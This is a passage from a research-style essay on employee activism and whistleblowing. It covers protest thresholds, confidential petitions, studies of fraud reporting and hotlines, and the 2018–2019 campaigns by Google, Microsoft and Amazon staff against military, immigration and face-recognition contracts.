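The gap in departure rates between protesters and other players varied widely by team. Rheinhardt and her co-authors scored each team's likely sympathy for the protest using the share of its coaches who were Black, whether its general manager was Black, the share of the owner's political donations that went to Democrats, and the share of fans who were very liberal. On a team that scored well below average, the predicted chance of leaving in a year was about 45 percent for protesters and 30 percent for others. On a team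 that scored well above average, the two groups had about the same chance. Protesters were also more likely than other players to move to a more sympathetic team.

Players who protested did not earn less overall in the five seasons from 2016. But Niven (2020) found in *Stifling Workplace Activism* that players who protested in 2017 were more likely than players of similar ability to take a pay cut in their next contract. These findings may both be correct, since they cover different seasons and Niven's concerns a single contract rather than five years of total pay.

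Football players are unusual workers, with short careers and a handful of possible employers. Some players may also have left by choice. The study tested one version of this objection and found that players in the last year of a contract, who had the most reason to expect a move, were no more likely to protest. Evidence from ordinary workplaces is thinner. Kellogg recorded surgeons disparaging the residents who supported reform, and a 1995 survey by Verta Taylor and Nicole Raeburn found that sociologists active on gay rights reported more bias in hiring and promotion than other gay sociologists did. The survey relied on respondents' own reports of how others had treated them.

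The players who protested tended to be those whose jobs were more secure. In 2017, protest was far more common among players with large guaranteed contracts and among those with a high reputation for their play, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effect of Economic Vulnerability on Protest Participation* (2019). Players were also safer protesting together, because a team can drop one kneeling player much more easily than it can drop all of them. After President Donald Trump called for teams to fire the protesters early in the 2017 season, whole teams began to demonstrate, some joined by their coaches and owners.

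### Thresholds and petitions

If protesting is safer in a group, each person's decision depends on what others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person will join. The threshold reflects how strongly someone feels and how much they have to lose, so two people with the same opinion can have very different thresholds.

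In a group of 100 employees with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 would protest alone. The person with a threshold of 1 would then join, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 had joined.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2 and the rest stay the same, the first person protests, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so the protest ends with one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51.

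Let N(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. If x people are protesting now, N(x) will be protesting next. The number of protesters grows from zero until N(x) equals x. In the first workforce, N(x) is one more than x until everybody has joined. In the second, N(1) is 1, so the protest stops growing at one person.

These two workforces are almost identical, but a manager would probably think that the first was in revolt and the second had only one disgruntled employee. The size of a protest is therefore a poor guide to what employees think. Comparisons between companies can mislead for the same reason, since the difference between a large protest at one firm and silence at another may be due to a single person.

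Organisers can repair a broken chain by collecting signatures in confidence and publishing the names only once a set number of people, K, have signed. Nobody's name can then appear with fewer than K − 1 others, so anyone with a threshold of K − 1 or lower can sign immediately. The petition reaches its target if N(K − 1), the number of such people, is at least K.

In the second workforce, a petition whose names are published only after three people sign would work. Three people have thresholds of 2 or lower, and they can all sign without waiting for each other. Once their names are public, the person with a threshold of 3 joins, and then everyone else does. The publication rule increases the protest from one person to 100, although nobody's threshold has changed.

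Choosing K is difficult when organisers do not know people's thresholds. Suppose that 60 of the 100 employees would each sign if at least 20 others did, and that the remaining 40 would never sign. An open petition gets no signatures, because nobody will go first. If names are published only once K people have signed, any K from 21 to 60 gets all 60 signatures. If K is 20, the 60 hold back because they could be named with only 19 others. If K is 61, the petition never reaches its target, and the names stay secret, which protects the people who signed.

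The model leaves several practical problems unsolved. Signers have to trust whoever holds the list, and a leak before the target is reached would expose them as part of the small group they wanted to avoid. Enough signatures to make signing safe may still be too few to worry management. The model also gives every signature equal weight, although some employees are much harder to replace than others.

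A confidential petition is less useful for warning of a hidden risk, because few colleagues can check the warning. If eight people have seen a worrying safety evaluation and the petition becomes public only after 50 people sign, at least 42 signers will not have seen the evaluation. The eight could set the threshold at five, but then the company could easily work out who had talked.

### Conditions for success and their limits

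Several conditions recur in this research, although no study tested them all together:

- Employees have somewhere to organise that opponents do not control. Kellogg's hospitals are the clearest evidence, and the results on employee networks fit.
- Some people with power are sympathetic, or at least disagree with each other. This helped the German campaigners and protected football players, and it made employee groups more likely to form.
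- Management can grant the request without much difficulty. Partner benefits were a definite policy that a company could copy, and Buchter's activists supplied the material themselves.
- Pressure or a persuasive example comes from outside. A resistant company that gives way is especially useful, though Chuang and his co-authors' results suggest that a strong employee group needs outside help less.
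- A few people are secure enough to go first, or a confidential petition lets people go together.

Most of these findings come from disputes over how employers treat their staff. Heucher, Alt and colleagues (2024), in *Catalyzing action on social and environmental challenges*, describe insiders' aims as distinct from an organisation's core strategies and operations. A campaign against a military contract or the release of a new model concerns those core operations, and meeting its demands could cost a company far more than insuring employees' partners.

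Companies may also be less likely to copy a rival that turns down a defence contract than one that offers partner benefits. Because companies compete for staff, each one that offered partner benefits gave its rivals a reason to do the same, whereas rivals would have to give up money to join a company in refusing defence contracts.

Animal Ask found no overall figure for how often employee activism changes policy. It warned that the best-documented campaigns are those with the most support and publicity, which probably makes success look more common than it is. Many of the campaigns on its list involved only a few percent of the workforce, but this doesn't show that a small minority is enough to succeed, because nobody has a matching list of small campaigns that failed unnoticed.

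Some visible campaigns failed too. Several hundred employees of the furniture company Wayfair, about 3.5 percent of its workforce, walked out over sales of beds to detention centres near the southern US border. Wayfair kept the contract and offered $100,000 to the Red Cross, slightly more than the $86,000 it had made on the sale. Among the cases Animal Ask lists, this is one of the closest to a dispute over a technology company's customers.

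Asking companies how they respond to activism does not solve the problem. In a survey of managers by Reitz and colleagues, which the review also describes, 47 percent of responses fell under seeking dialogue with activists and another 13 percent under actively encouraging them. The researchers cautioned that junior employees might view those responses differently.

Almost none of this research covers warnings of hidden risk, which are more like the cases studied in research on individuals who report wrongdoing.

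## 1985 to 2020: research on who reports wrongdoing and what follows

Research on whistleblowing mostly concerns fraud, waste, theft and the mistreatment of staff. Researchers have surveyed employees, read court filings and press reports, and more recently analysed employees' reports to company hotlines. Each method misses different people, which explains some of the apparent contradictions in the results.

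### Four decisions

In the 1985 paper that supplied the standard definition of whistleblowing, Near and Miceli also described it as a process of four decisions. The employee makes the first two and the organisation makes the others:

1. Having noticed something, the employee judges whether it is wrong.
2. The employee decides whether to report it, which includes choosing whom to tell.
3. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity.
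4. The organisation decides whether to punish the employee.

The sequence can repeat. Someone whose report to an ombudsman has no effect may go to a newspaper, and someone whose managers punish her for reporting may then report the punishment.

Near and Miceli predicted, largely from general theories of motivation and power, that people would be more likely to report wrongdoing if it was serious, they had clear evidence of it and they knew where to report it. They also expected more reporting from people who could find another job or rely on their families for support. They tested some of these predictions in a survey of nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees at 15 organisations. In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (1985), they found that people who had seen wrongdoing were more likely to report it if it was serious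 and they had convincing evidence.

Many people stay silent because they expect a report to achieve nothing. In a 1981 survey of US federal employees, about 80 percent of respondents named the chance of success as one of the two things that would matter most to them, while about 40 percent named protection from retaliation. *The Sound of Silence*, from Canada's Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, describes a survey that asked Canadian public servants why they had not spoken up about inappropriate behaviour. Fifty-four percent thought it would make no difference, and 45 percent feared reprisal.

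Near and Miceli suggest that people consider retaliation only once they think a report might work. A simple version of the theory of motivation they use shows why. An employee reports wrongdoing if pB is greater than qC, where p is the chance that a report stops it, B is the value she places on stopping it, q is the chance of retaliation and C is the harm retaliation would do her. If p is zero, she has no reason to report even with perfect protection, because both sides are then zero. A company that protects people who report problems but ignores their reports should therefore expect few reports.

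### What makes a report effective

Near and Miceli explain an organisation's response to a whistleblower mostly by how much each depends on the other. Like an activist, a whistleblower is safer and harder to ignore if she is difficult to replace. If her standing would lead outsiders to believe her, managers also have a reason to deal with the problem before she goes public. One early test of this idea used crude measures and got mixed results.

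The evidence has to persuade somebody with the power to stop the activity. The outcome also depends on how much the company relies on the wrongdoing. A manufacturer that dumps waste illegally can stop fairly easily if a legal disposal site is nearby and cheap. If legal disposal would make its main product unprofitable, the manufacturer has a strong reason to dispute the report and discredit the person who made it.

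In *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, Near (1995) called empirical research on what makes whistleblowers effective "woefully absent". There was some evidence on the effects of formal procedures. *Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process* draws on three sets of studies, one of which compared US states with and without whistleblowing statutes. Legal procedures did not seem to make organisations respond better, whereas procedures that organisations designed themselves had more positive effects for both sides. This may be partly because organisations that set up a good procedure already want to hear about problems.

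### Intending to report and actually reporting

Studying people at the moment they discover wrongdoing is difficult, so many researchers describe an invented case and ask people what they would do. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more closely related to whether people intended to report than to whether they had done so.

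This means that a factor that looks important in a questionnaire may matter much less in a real case, though it does not tell us what share of people who intend to report go on to do it. For example, people who were closer to the wrongdoer said they were more willing to report, which surprised the researchers, but people may not do so when the wrongdoer is a real friend. In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) complained that scholars kept repeating the worry about intentions without testing it, and had made little progress since 2005.

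Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also found that features of the workplace might be the best predictors of retaliation. This fits the study of American football players, in which the risk to protesters depended heavily on the team. An employee deciding whether to report wrongdoing can probably judge her risk of retaliation better from how her employer treated the last person who reported it than from her own good record.

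### Corporate fraud, retaliation and rewards

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) is the best-known study of real cases. It started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. It included only suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and excluded those that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 frauds, which are described as alleged because the companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing.

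For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who first brought the fraud to light. Managers or the board revealed 64 of the frauds themselves. Other people exposed the remaining 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers (investors who bet that a share price will fall) | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
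| Media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other government bodies | 20 | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

Employees were the largest group, although they exposed only about one in eight of all 216 frauds. Their true share may be higher, because the study would credit the media if a journalist published an employee's secret tip. The study also credits only whoever started the scandal. For the energy company Enron, it credits the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the Enron whistleblower.

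In 82 percent of the cases where the employee's name was public, the employee claimed to have lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly after coming forward. In ten other cases, the employees stayed anonymous. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, said that co-workers had shunned him and that if he had it to do over again, "I wouldn't."

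The 82 percent figure comes from a small, unusual sample. Dyck and his co-authors think it understates the danger, because people who expected the worst punishment would have kept quiet. But exposing a fraud at a large listed company threatens managers far more than most reports do, so the figure does not measure the risk of reporting a problem to a supervisor or a hotline.

Three whistleblower suits in the sample, brought under the US False Claims Act, ended in rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after waits of five to ten years. The Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Jim Alderson, who received the $70 million for exposing fraud at the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and lived in five towns over the next decade.

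To test whether money encourages people to come forward, Dyck and his co-authors compared healthcare with other industries. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so employees there are more likely to qualify for a reward. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41 percent) but 19 of the 135 frauds elsewhere (14 percent). The gap remained after the researchers accounted for regulation and the industry's typical number of management layers. Rewards did not seem to attract weak cases either, since the researchers' filters removed a smaller share of lawsuits in healthcare than elsewhere.

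A gap this large is hard to dismiss, though seven cases are not many and healthcare differs from other industries in ways the researchers could not measure. Other research is consistent with it. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes work by Heemin Lee, who found that laws offering rewards can help deter fraud as well as expose it.

There was less evidence that legal protection alone had helped. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened job protection for employees who reported fraud, yet the share of exposed frauds that employees brought to light fell from 18 percent to 13 percent. The 13 percent represents only 5 of 38 cases, too few to show that the law failed. Dyck and his co-authors suggest that keeping one's job is small compensation for being ostracised, and is no help if the fraud bankrupts the company.

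### Why more hotline reports can be a good sign

Most reports never reach a court or a newspaper. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports by employees at more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems to over half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

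According to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in total.

The number of reports depends on both how many problems a company has and how willing employees are to mention them. Suppose one company has 100 problems and employees report 10 percent of them, while another has 50 problems and employees report 60 percent. The second company looks worse because it receives 30 reports rather than 10, even though it has only 20 problems that management has not heard about, compared with 90 at the first. In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch compare the second company to a family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table, where the parents can help.

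An article on NAVEX Global's website (2018) describes executive teams whose stated goal was to receive no hotline reports. A company can easily meet that goal by not telling employees the hotline exists.

The finding does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules. According to the article on NAVEX's site, companies with more active systems also tended to be older and more profitable. NAVEX has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The study compared different companies, so a sudden jump in reports at one company is not necessarily good news; it depends on what the reports are about.

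### Why most people report internally first

Near and Miceli cite case studies from 1981 in which the great majority of corporate whistleblowers considered themselves loyal employees. They believed senior managers did not know about the problem and would want to know. They went outside the company only after managers had rejected their complaints and punished them. Other people go outside immediately because they do not know the internal procedure, do not trust it, or think publicity will protect them.

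Case studies mostly cover people who went public. Employees whose managers listened and quickly fixed the problem had no reason to do so, and outsiders rarely hear about them. The case studies may therefore overstate how often employers reject and punish people who report internally. This bias doesn't weaken the finding that most people report internally first, because including the missing cases would make internal reporting look even more common.

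Other gaps could bias the result in the opposite direction. An anonymous source who went straight to a journalist may never appear in a case study. Whistleblowers also have a reason to say they tried internal channels first, since it makes them look more reasonable. Still, employees at about a thousand companies made nearly two million internal reports, while Dyck and his co-authors found 26 large frauds that employees had exposed. These numbers cover different companies and very different kinds of problems, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate, but internal reporting is almost certainly far more common.

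### How warnings about AI differ from reports of fraud

Accounting fraud is already illegal, and it usually leaves ledgers, invoices and emails that an investigator can check. An AI safety researcher who thinks her company's next model could help someone make a biological weapon is making a forecast. The company may not be breaking any rule, and experts may disagree about the test results. On Near and Miceli's account, she is therefore less likely to report her concern and less likely to persuade anyone if she does.

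Cancelling a release at an employee's request may also cost a company more than ending accounting fraud. A company that stops falsifying its accounts can still sell its products, but cancelling a release is more like a manufacturer giving up its main product.

The reward system also fits badly, because the False Claims Act pays a share of the money the government recovers, and a disaster that has not happened produces no money to recover. Laws against fraud do little to help an employee whose company has been honest about a risk she considers unacceptable. Since 2024, legislators have been trying to write protections that specifically cover dangers from AI.

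It would also be hard to repeat the fraud study for AI warnings. Investigators can usually establish what a company's accounts should have shown, even years later. But if a company delays a model because of a warning and nothing bad happens, nobody can be sure the warning was right. Roger Boisjoly's warning about the space shuttle's seals was confirmed because his managers overruled him and the joint failed. A collection of proven warnings would therefore consist mostly of warnings that companies had ignored, making internal reporting look less effective than it is.

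Some reports from AI companies would resemble reports of ordinary fraud. If a company publicly claims to have tested a model for dangerous abilities and an employee has records showing that it did not, an investigator can compare the claim with the records. The lesson about hotlines also partly applies, since a company that receives no safety reports may have staff who think reporting is pointless. But somebody has to be able to investigate the reports that do come in. A personnel officer can look into theft or harassment, but it takes an expert to judge whether a safety evaluation underestimated what a model can do, and the company's best experts may be the people who ran the evaluation.

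## 2018 and 2019: Google staff against Project Maven and a censored search engine

The best-known protest by technology workers began in the autumn of 2017, when a few Google employees objected to Project Maven, a military contract, and took their concerns to management. When that achieved nothing, they told their colleagues, and thousands signed a petition. Google decided in June 2018 not to renew the contract. Staff at Microsoft and Amazon organised similar petitions in 2018 and 2019, but their managers kept the contracts.

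### The contract

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up the military's use of machine learning, starting with drone video. The department's drones recorded far more footage than analysts could watch. The software was meant to pick out vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories. Conger and Cameron wrote in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that it also let the military track people as they came and went.

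Google won its part of the work in September 2017 and did not announce it. The contract went through another company, ECS Federal, and its terms barred press releases without mutual consent. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes emails in which Google's defence sales team discussed the deal. The sales executive Aileen Black expected Google to receive $15 million over 18 months and the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year. She also connected Maven to the Pentagon's wider move to cloud computing. Google hoped to win the main contract for that move, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), worth $10 billion over ten years.

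Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, warned in the same emails that the contract was "red meat to the media". Black predicted that the news would get out eventually and suggested that Google release it on its own terms, but Google did not.

### From internal complaint to petition

One of the organisers, who used the name Kim, described the campaign to Ben Tarnoff after it ended. By January 2018 at least a dozen teams knew about Maven. Objectors from several parts of the company, including the cloud business and DeepMind, raised concerns through official channels and with Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud. Human resources and ethics compliance staff dismissed their concerns. The objectors then wrote about the project on Google's internal social network, where many colleagues responded angrily.

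Word spread through the company in late February, and Conger and Cameron broke the story on 6 March. Google told them that it was supplying open-source software for use on unclassified data, that the technology flagged images for people to review, and that its uses were "non-offensive".

The objectors then wrote an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About 100 people signed on the first night, and the total passed 1,000 within a day. At a company-wide meeting, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work asked what voice employees had besides the question session. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied that being able to ask the question was her voice, and that very few companies would allow it. Kim agreed that very few companies would, but said almost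 everyone found the remark out of touch. Hundreds more people signed the letter that day.

Published counts of the signatures differ mainly because people kept signing:

- On 4 April, Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported more than 3,100.
- In May, Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000.
- After the June decision, Tarnoff gave the total as nearly 5,000.

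Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees that spring, so between 4 and 6 percent of them signed.

Supporters also started their own projects. Some collected personal statements, while others submitted questions to every company-wide meeting and got colleagues to vote them up the list. One group made jokes about Maven every day on Google's internal meme generator, and managers began using the memes to gauge how much staff were talking about the project. Employees could do all this on the company's own systems because Google had a tradition of letting them criticise its decisions. The company has since closed many of these forums and dismissed some organisers.

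Managers responded with more meetings, including three two-hour sessions for the American, European and Asian offices that any employee could join. They said they were drafting ethical principles but could not pause the business in the meantime. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, and Kim recalled managers saying that it was not part of any wider collaboration with the Pentagon. On 12 April the website Defense One, citing conversations with Pentagon officials, reported that Maven was a pilot for such a collaboration. Kim thought the discovery of these false assurances hurt the leadership as much as anything the organisers did.

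The Google staff also had support from outside the company. In April the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of industry employees, started a petition asking other companies to refuse Pentagon work. In May academics published a letter backing the staff. Its signers included Terry Winograd, who had been Google co-founder Larry Page's doctoral adviser.

About a dozen employees resigned that spring, according to Gizmodo, which spoke to several of them. Tarnoff wrote of "dozens", but Gizmodo's figure seems more reliable because its sources had seen an internal document that collected employees' reasons for leaving. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal work, or that Google should do no military work at all. Others were more troubled by how executives had handled the objections. One realised they could no longer recommend Google to others and wondered why they were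 still there.

A much smaller group threatened Google's plans more directly by refusing to build a security feature. According to *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022), managers had asked nine respected software engineers to build an "air gap", a physical separation between machines holding government data and all others. Without it, Google would struggle to compete with Amazon and Microsoft for secure government work. The feature was not especially difficult, and Google could have found other people to build it, but managers did not want to alienate engineers with so much influence over their colleagues.

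### The June 2018 decision

On 1 June Greene told the cloud staff that Google would not renew the contract. People with knowledge of the announcement told The Intercept (2018) that work would continue until March 2019 and that Google had not ruled out other military AI contracts. The decision not to renew astonished Kim. Some campaigners had been losing heart, and the contract's critics had seen little sign that management was about to give way.

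The evidence that the protest caused the decision is unusually direct. *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (The Next Web, 2018) reports that Greene attributed it to the backlash, and *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reports that the company hoped to head off a rebellion. It is harder to tell how much of the pressure came from the staff and how much from the press. The emails predicting $250 million a year appeared on 31 May, one day before Greene's announcement, and Li's warning shows that executives had worried about publicity from the start. But journalists depended on employees for much of what they published.

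On 7 June Google released a set of AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and uses that broke accepted principles of international law and human rights. Greene (2018), the head of Google Cloud, wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that the company would not support AI for weaponised systems but would continue to support the military in other ways.

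The petition's signers had asked for much more. The ban on weapons covered technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others do so. Google had always said that Maven was not for offensive use, so it could have argued that Maven was allowed. Another clause permitted technologies likely to cause overall harm if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

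In October Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, which Belfield lists among the events that followed the protest. Google may not have given up much, though, since Amazon and Microsoft already offered cloud services for secret government data and Google did not.

### Project Dragonfly

In August 2018 a leak revealed that Google was developing a censored search engine for China, called Project Dragonfly. Google had stopped running a censored search service in mainland China in 2010. The new one would have blocked websites and search terms on subjects such as democracy, human rights and peaceful protest. Only a few hundred employees had known about it.

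Most staff therefore learned of their company's plans from the news. About 1,400 signed an internal letter that month saying they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work. They asked for more openness and for a say in how the company reviewed such projects. Pichai told employees that the work was exploratory and that Google was not close to launching anything.

Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist at Google who did not work on Dragonfly, spent August asking questions about it inside the company. He resigned at the end of the month because the answers did not satisfy him. He thought the project broke the human rights commitment in Google's AI principles, which were less than three months old. He explained his reasons publicly and wrote to US senators. As one person asking questions, he had little leverage over Google, but after leaving he could describe the dispute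 under his own name, while most colleagues who agreed with him stayed anonymous.

In November 2018 a group of employees published an open letter demanding that Google cancel Dragonfly. Belfield quotes an email that two organisers sent with the letter, in which they called fighting one dubious project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". The press reported in December that work on Dragonfly had largely stopped. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project.

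The employees' share of the credit is less clear for Dragonfly than for Maven. Human rights groups, members of Congress and the US vice-president had all attacked the project. According to the December reports, Google's privacy staff had also objected, because the Dragonfly team was studying search queries from a Chinese website without the usual privacy review. The team lost access to that data, which made the search engine much harder to build. This routine internal check may have had more effect than the petitions, but the privacy staff might have found it harder to insist on a review while the project was still secret.

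### Campaigns at Microsoft and Amazon

In June 2018, while the Trump administration was separating migrant families at the Mexican border, Microsoft employees asked their chief executive, Satya Nadella, to end the company's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Nadella condemned the separations, but Microsoft kept the contract, which he said covered email, calendars and document management and had nothing to do with the separations.

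The following year hundreds of employees at GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, asked the company to drop its own contract with ICE. More than 700 outside developers supported them. GitHub's chief executive said the contract was worth less than $200,000 and was not financially important, but he would not cancel it.

Microsoft had won a $480 million contract to supply the US Army with headsets based on HoloLens, which overlays digital images on what the wearer sees. In February 2019 employees wrote to Nadella that they had not signed up to develop weapons, and asked him to cancel the contract. Nadella replied publicly that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. The company had already said that employees who objected to military work could ask to move to another team. In 2021 the army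 ordered more headsets in a deal worth up to $21.9 billion.

At Amazon, the dispute was over Rekognition, a face-recognition service it sold to police forces. Boag and colleagues trace the criticism to outsiders. Researchers showed in February 2018 that commercial computer vision models did worse on women and on people with dark skin, and in May the American Civil Liberties Union and other civil rights groups called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to governments. In June, 500 employees signed a letter with a similar demand. They also wanted Amazon to stop hosting the data company Palantir and other partners that helped ICE. Amazon kept selling the service, and another group of employees repeated the Palantir demand in July 2019.

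Amazon changed its policy only after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020 and millions of people joined protests against racism and police violence. In June IBM said it would stop selling face-recognition software, and the next day Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year. It extended the suspension indefinitely in May 2021. Boag and colleagues count this as a success for a long campaign by researchers, activists and employees, whose proposals were ready when companies needed to respond. That is plausible, but the 2018 letter had failed on its own, and Amazon would probably have kept ignoring it without the protests.

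### Two explanations

Belfield attributes the success of activism by AI researchers up to 2020 mainly to the bargaining power that comes from scarce skills and to a shared culture. AI researchers attended the same few conferences, shared papers and code freely, and had similar ideas about professional responsibility. They had also acted together before. In April 2018, for instance, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre it ran with an arms company, and KAIST soon promised not to work on autonomous weapons.

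Belfield also describes employees as veto players, people who must agree before a change can happen. Google's management and the Pentagon seem to have assumed that only they had to agree, but the employees' agreement turned out to be necessary too.

This explains why Google's managers listened, but not why Microsoft's and Amazon's refused. All three companies hired from the same pool of engineers and researchers, who had read the same papers and could find other jobs just as easily. Belfield acknowledges that the campaigns over immigration enforcement had not clearly succeeded, but does not explain the difference.

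The argument might still hold if it is limited to contracts that needed new work from people who might refuse to do it, as Maven and the air gap did. Rekognition was already on sale, and Microsoft's ICE contract covered standard office software, so the objectors had no work to withhold. HoloLens does not fit, because the army's headset needed years of special engineering. But Microsoft made it easier for objectors to stay by offering to move them to other teams, and it could staff the project with people who did not mind.

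Boag and colleagues classified 150 ethics-related actions from a public archive of protests in the technology industry. Of these, 73 were letters or petitions, 13 were assemblies and 11 were protest strikes. In several early successes, mostly in 2017 and 2018, only 1 to 3 percent of the workforce took part. Boag and colleagues think these petitions worked partly because companies feared losing recruits and did not yet know how serious the threat was. Managers later learned they could tolerate some bad press and wait for a campaign to fade.

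The dates only partly support this explanation. The Microsoft letter about ICE and the Amazon letter about Rekognition both came in June 2018, the same month as Google's decision on Maven, so neither company had time to learn from it. The explanation fits the 2019 protests over HoloLens and GitHub better.

Boag and colleagues also borrow the labour organiser Jane McAlevey's rule that workers need more power to win concessions that cost an employer more. In 2016 and 2017, for example, more than 2,800 technology workers pledged not to help build a registry of Muslims, and most large technology companies made similar commitments. These commitments cost the companies almost nothing, because nobody had offered them a contract to build one. GitHub looks like an exception, since it refused to give up a tiny contract. But its managers, like Microsoft's, were probably thinking about other customers,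 who might wonder whether staff would object to working for them next.

That wider damage is probably the most important difference between the companies. Microsoft and Amazon already had large government businesses and were competing for JEDI. Google had much less government work to lose, but a great deal of goodwill from the public and recruits. Its leaders also seem to have been less sure of themselves. Li had worried about the contract from the beginning, whereas Nadella and Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, defended military work in public. This fits the earlier finding that protest works best where senior managers are already divided.

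The share of employees who signed may also have mattered. At most a few hundred people signed the HoloLens letter, well under 1 percent of Microsoft's workforce, while at least 4 percent of Google's signed the Maven petition. But the hundreds who signed at GitHub were a far larger share of its small staff, so turnout alone cannot explain the results.

All of these explanations are uncertain because there are so few cases. Boag and colleagues warn that the archive draws mainly on English-language news, often lacks the number of participants, and records separate actions rather than whole campaigns. They were also guessing at organisers' strategies from outside.

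### What the concessions achieved

The four tests of success give different results for these campaigns, and even for the two things that Google conceded over Maven:

| Campaign | Promise | Changed decision | Lasted | Outcome in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Other companies did the work |
| Google's weapons pledge | Yes | Perhaps, in the case of JEDI | Until February 2025 | Unclear |
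| Dragonfly | Yes | Yes, with other pressures | No known revival | Search in China remained censored, without Google's help |
| Microsoft and GitHub contracts with ICE | No | No | – | None visible |
| HoloLens | No | No | – | None visible |
| Rekognition | Not until 2020 | Not until 2020, after mass protests | Extended indefinitely in 2021 | Police could buy from other suppliers |

Maven continued after Google left. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) reported on an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice-president at Google, told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over the work. That company would run part of it on ordinary Google Cloud servers, an arrangement Google's internal ethics review had approved. Google no longer built the software but could still earn money from running it. Later that month The Intercept (2019) linked Maven to Anduril, a new defence company. Palantir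 later became a main supplier of the project's software and won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in 2024.

When people said that somebody else would build the technology anyway, Kim answered that a refusal at one company encourages workers elsewhere to refuse too. Workers elsewhere did start petitions that month, but their employers carried on. The protests probably delayed the Pentagon. Belfield thought in 2020 that they had temporarily paused cooperation between the US military and technology companies, and had perhaps complicated it for longer. Nobody has measured how much slower or worse Maven was without Google's engineers. The military could keep using the open-source software that Google had already released.

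The weapons pledge lasted more than six and a half years. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the list of banned applications was still on Google's website on 30 January 2025. Google removed it on 4 February. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the change came just weeks into Donald Trump's second presidency. According to *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025), a spokesperson who was asked to explain the change sent a company blog post arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI.

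The pledge was a statement on a website, with no contract or law behind it, and the employees who had won it had no say in whether Google kept it. After five years it would have seemed a lasting change, but in 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

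## 2019 to 2025: employers respond with dismissals, rules and contract terms

Google staff had organised against Project Maven on the company's own forums, and they could read about most other teams' work. In 2019 managers began to restrict both discussion and access. Fortune (2019) reported that they had ended the freewheeling weekly all-staff meetings, limited which internal documents employees could open, and issued guidelines discouraging political talk at the office. The document limits mattered most to activists, who had to learn about a contract before they could object to it.

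### Google's dismissals in 2019

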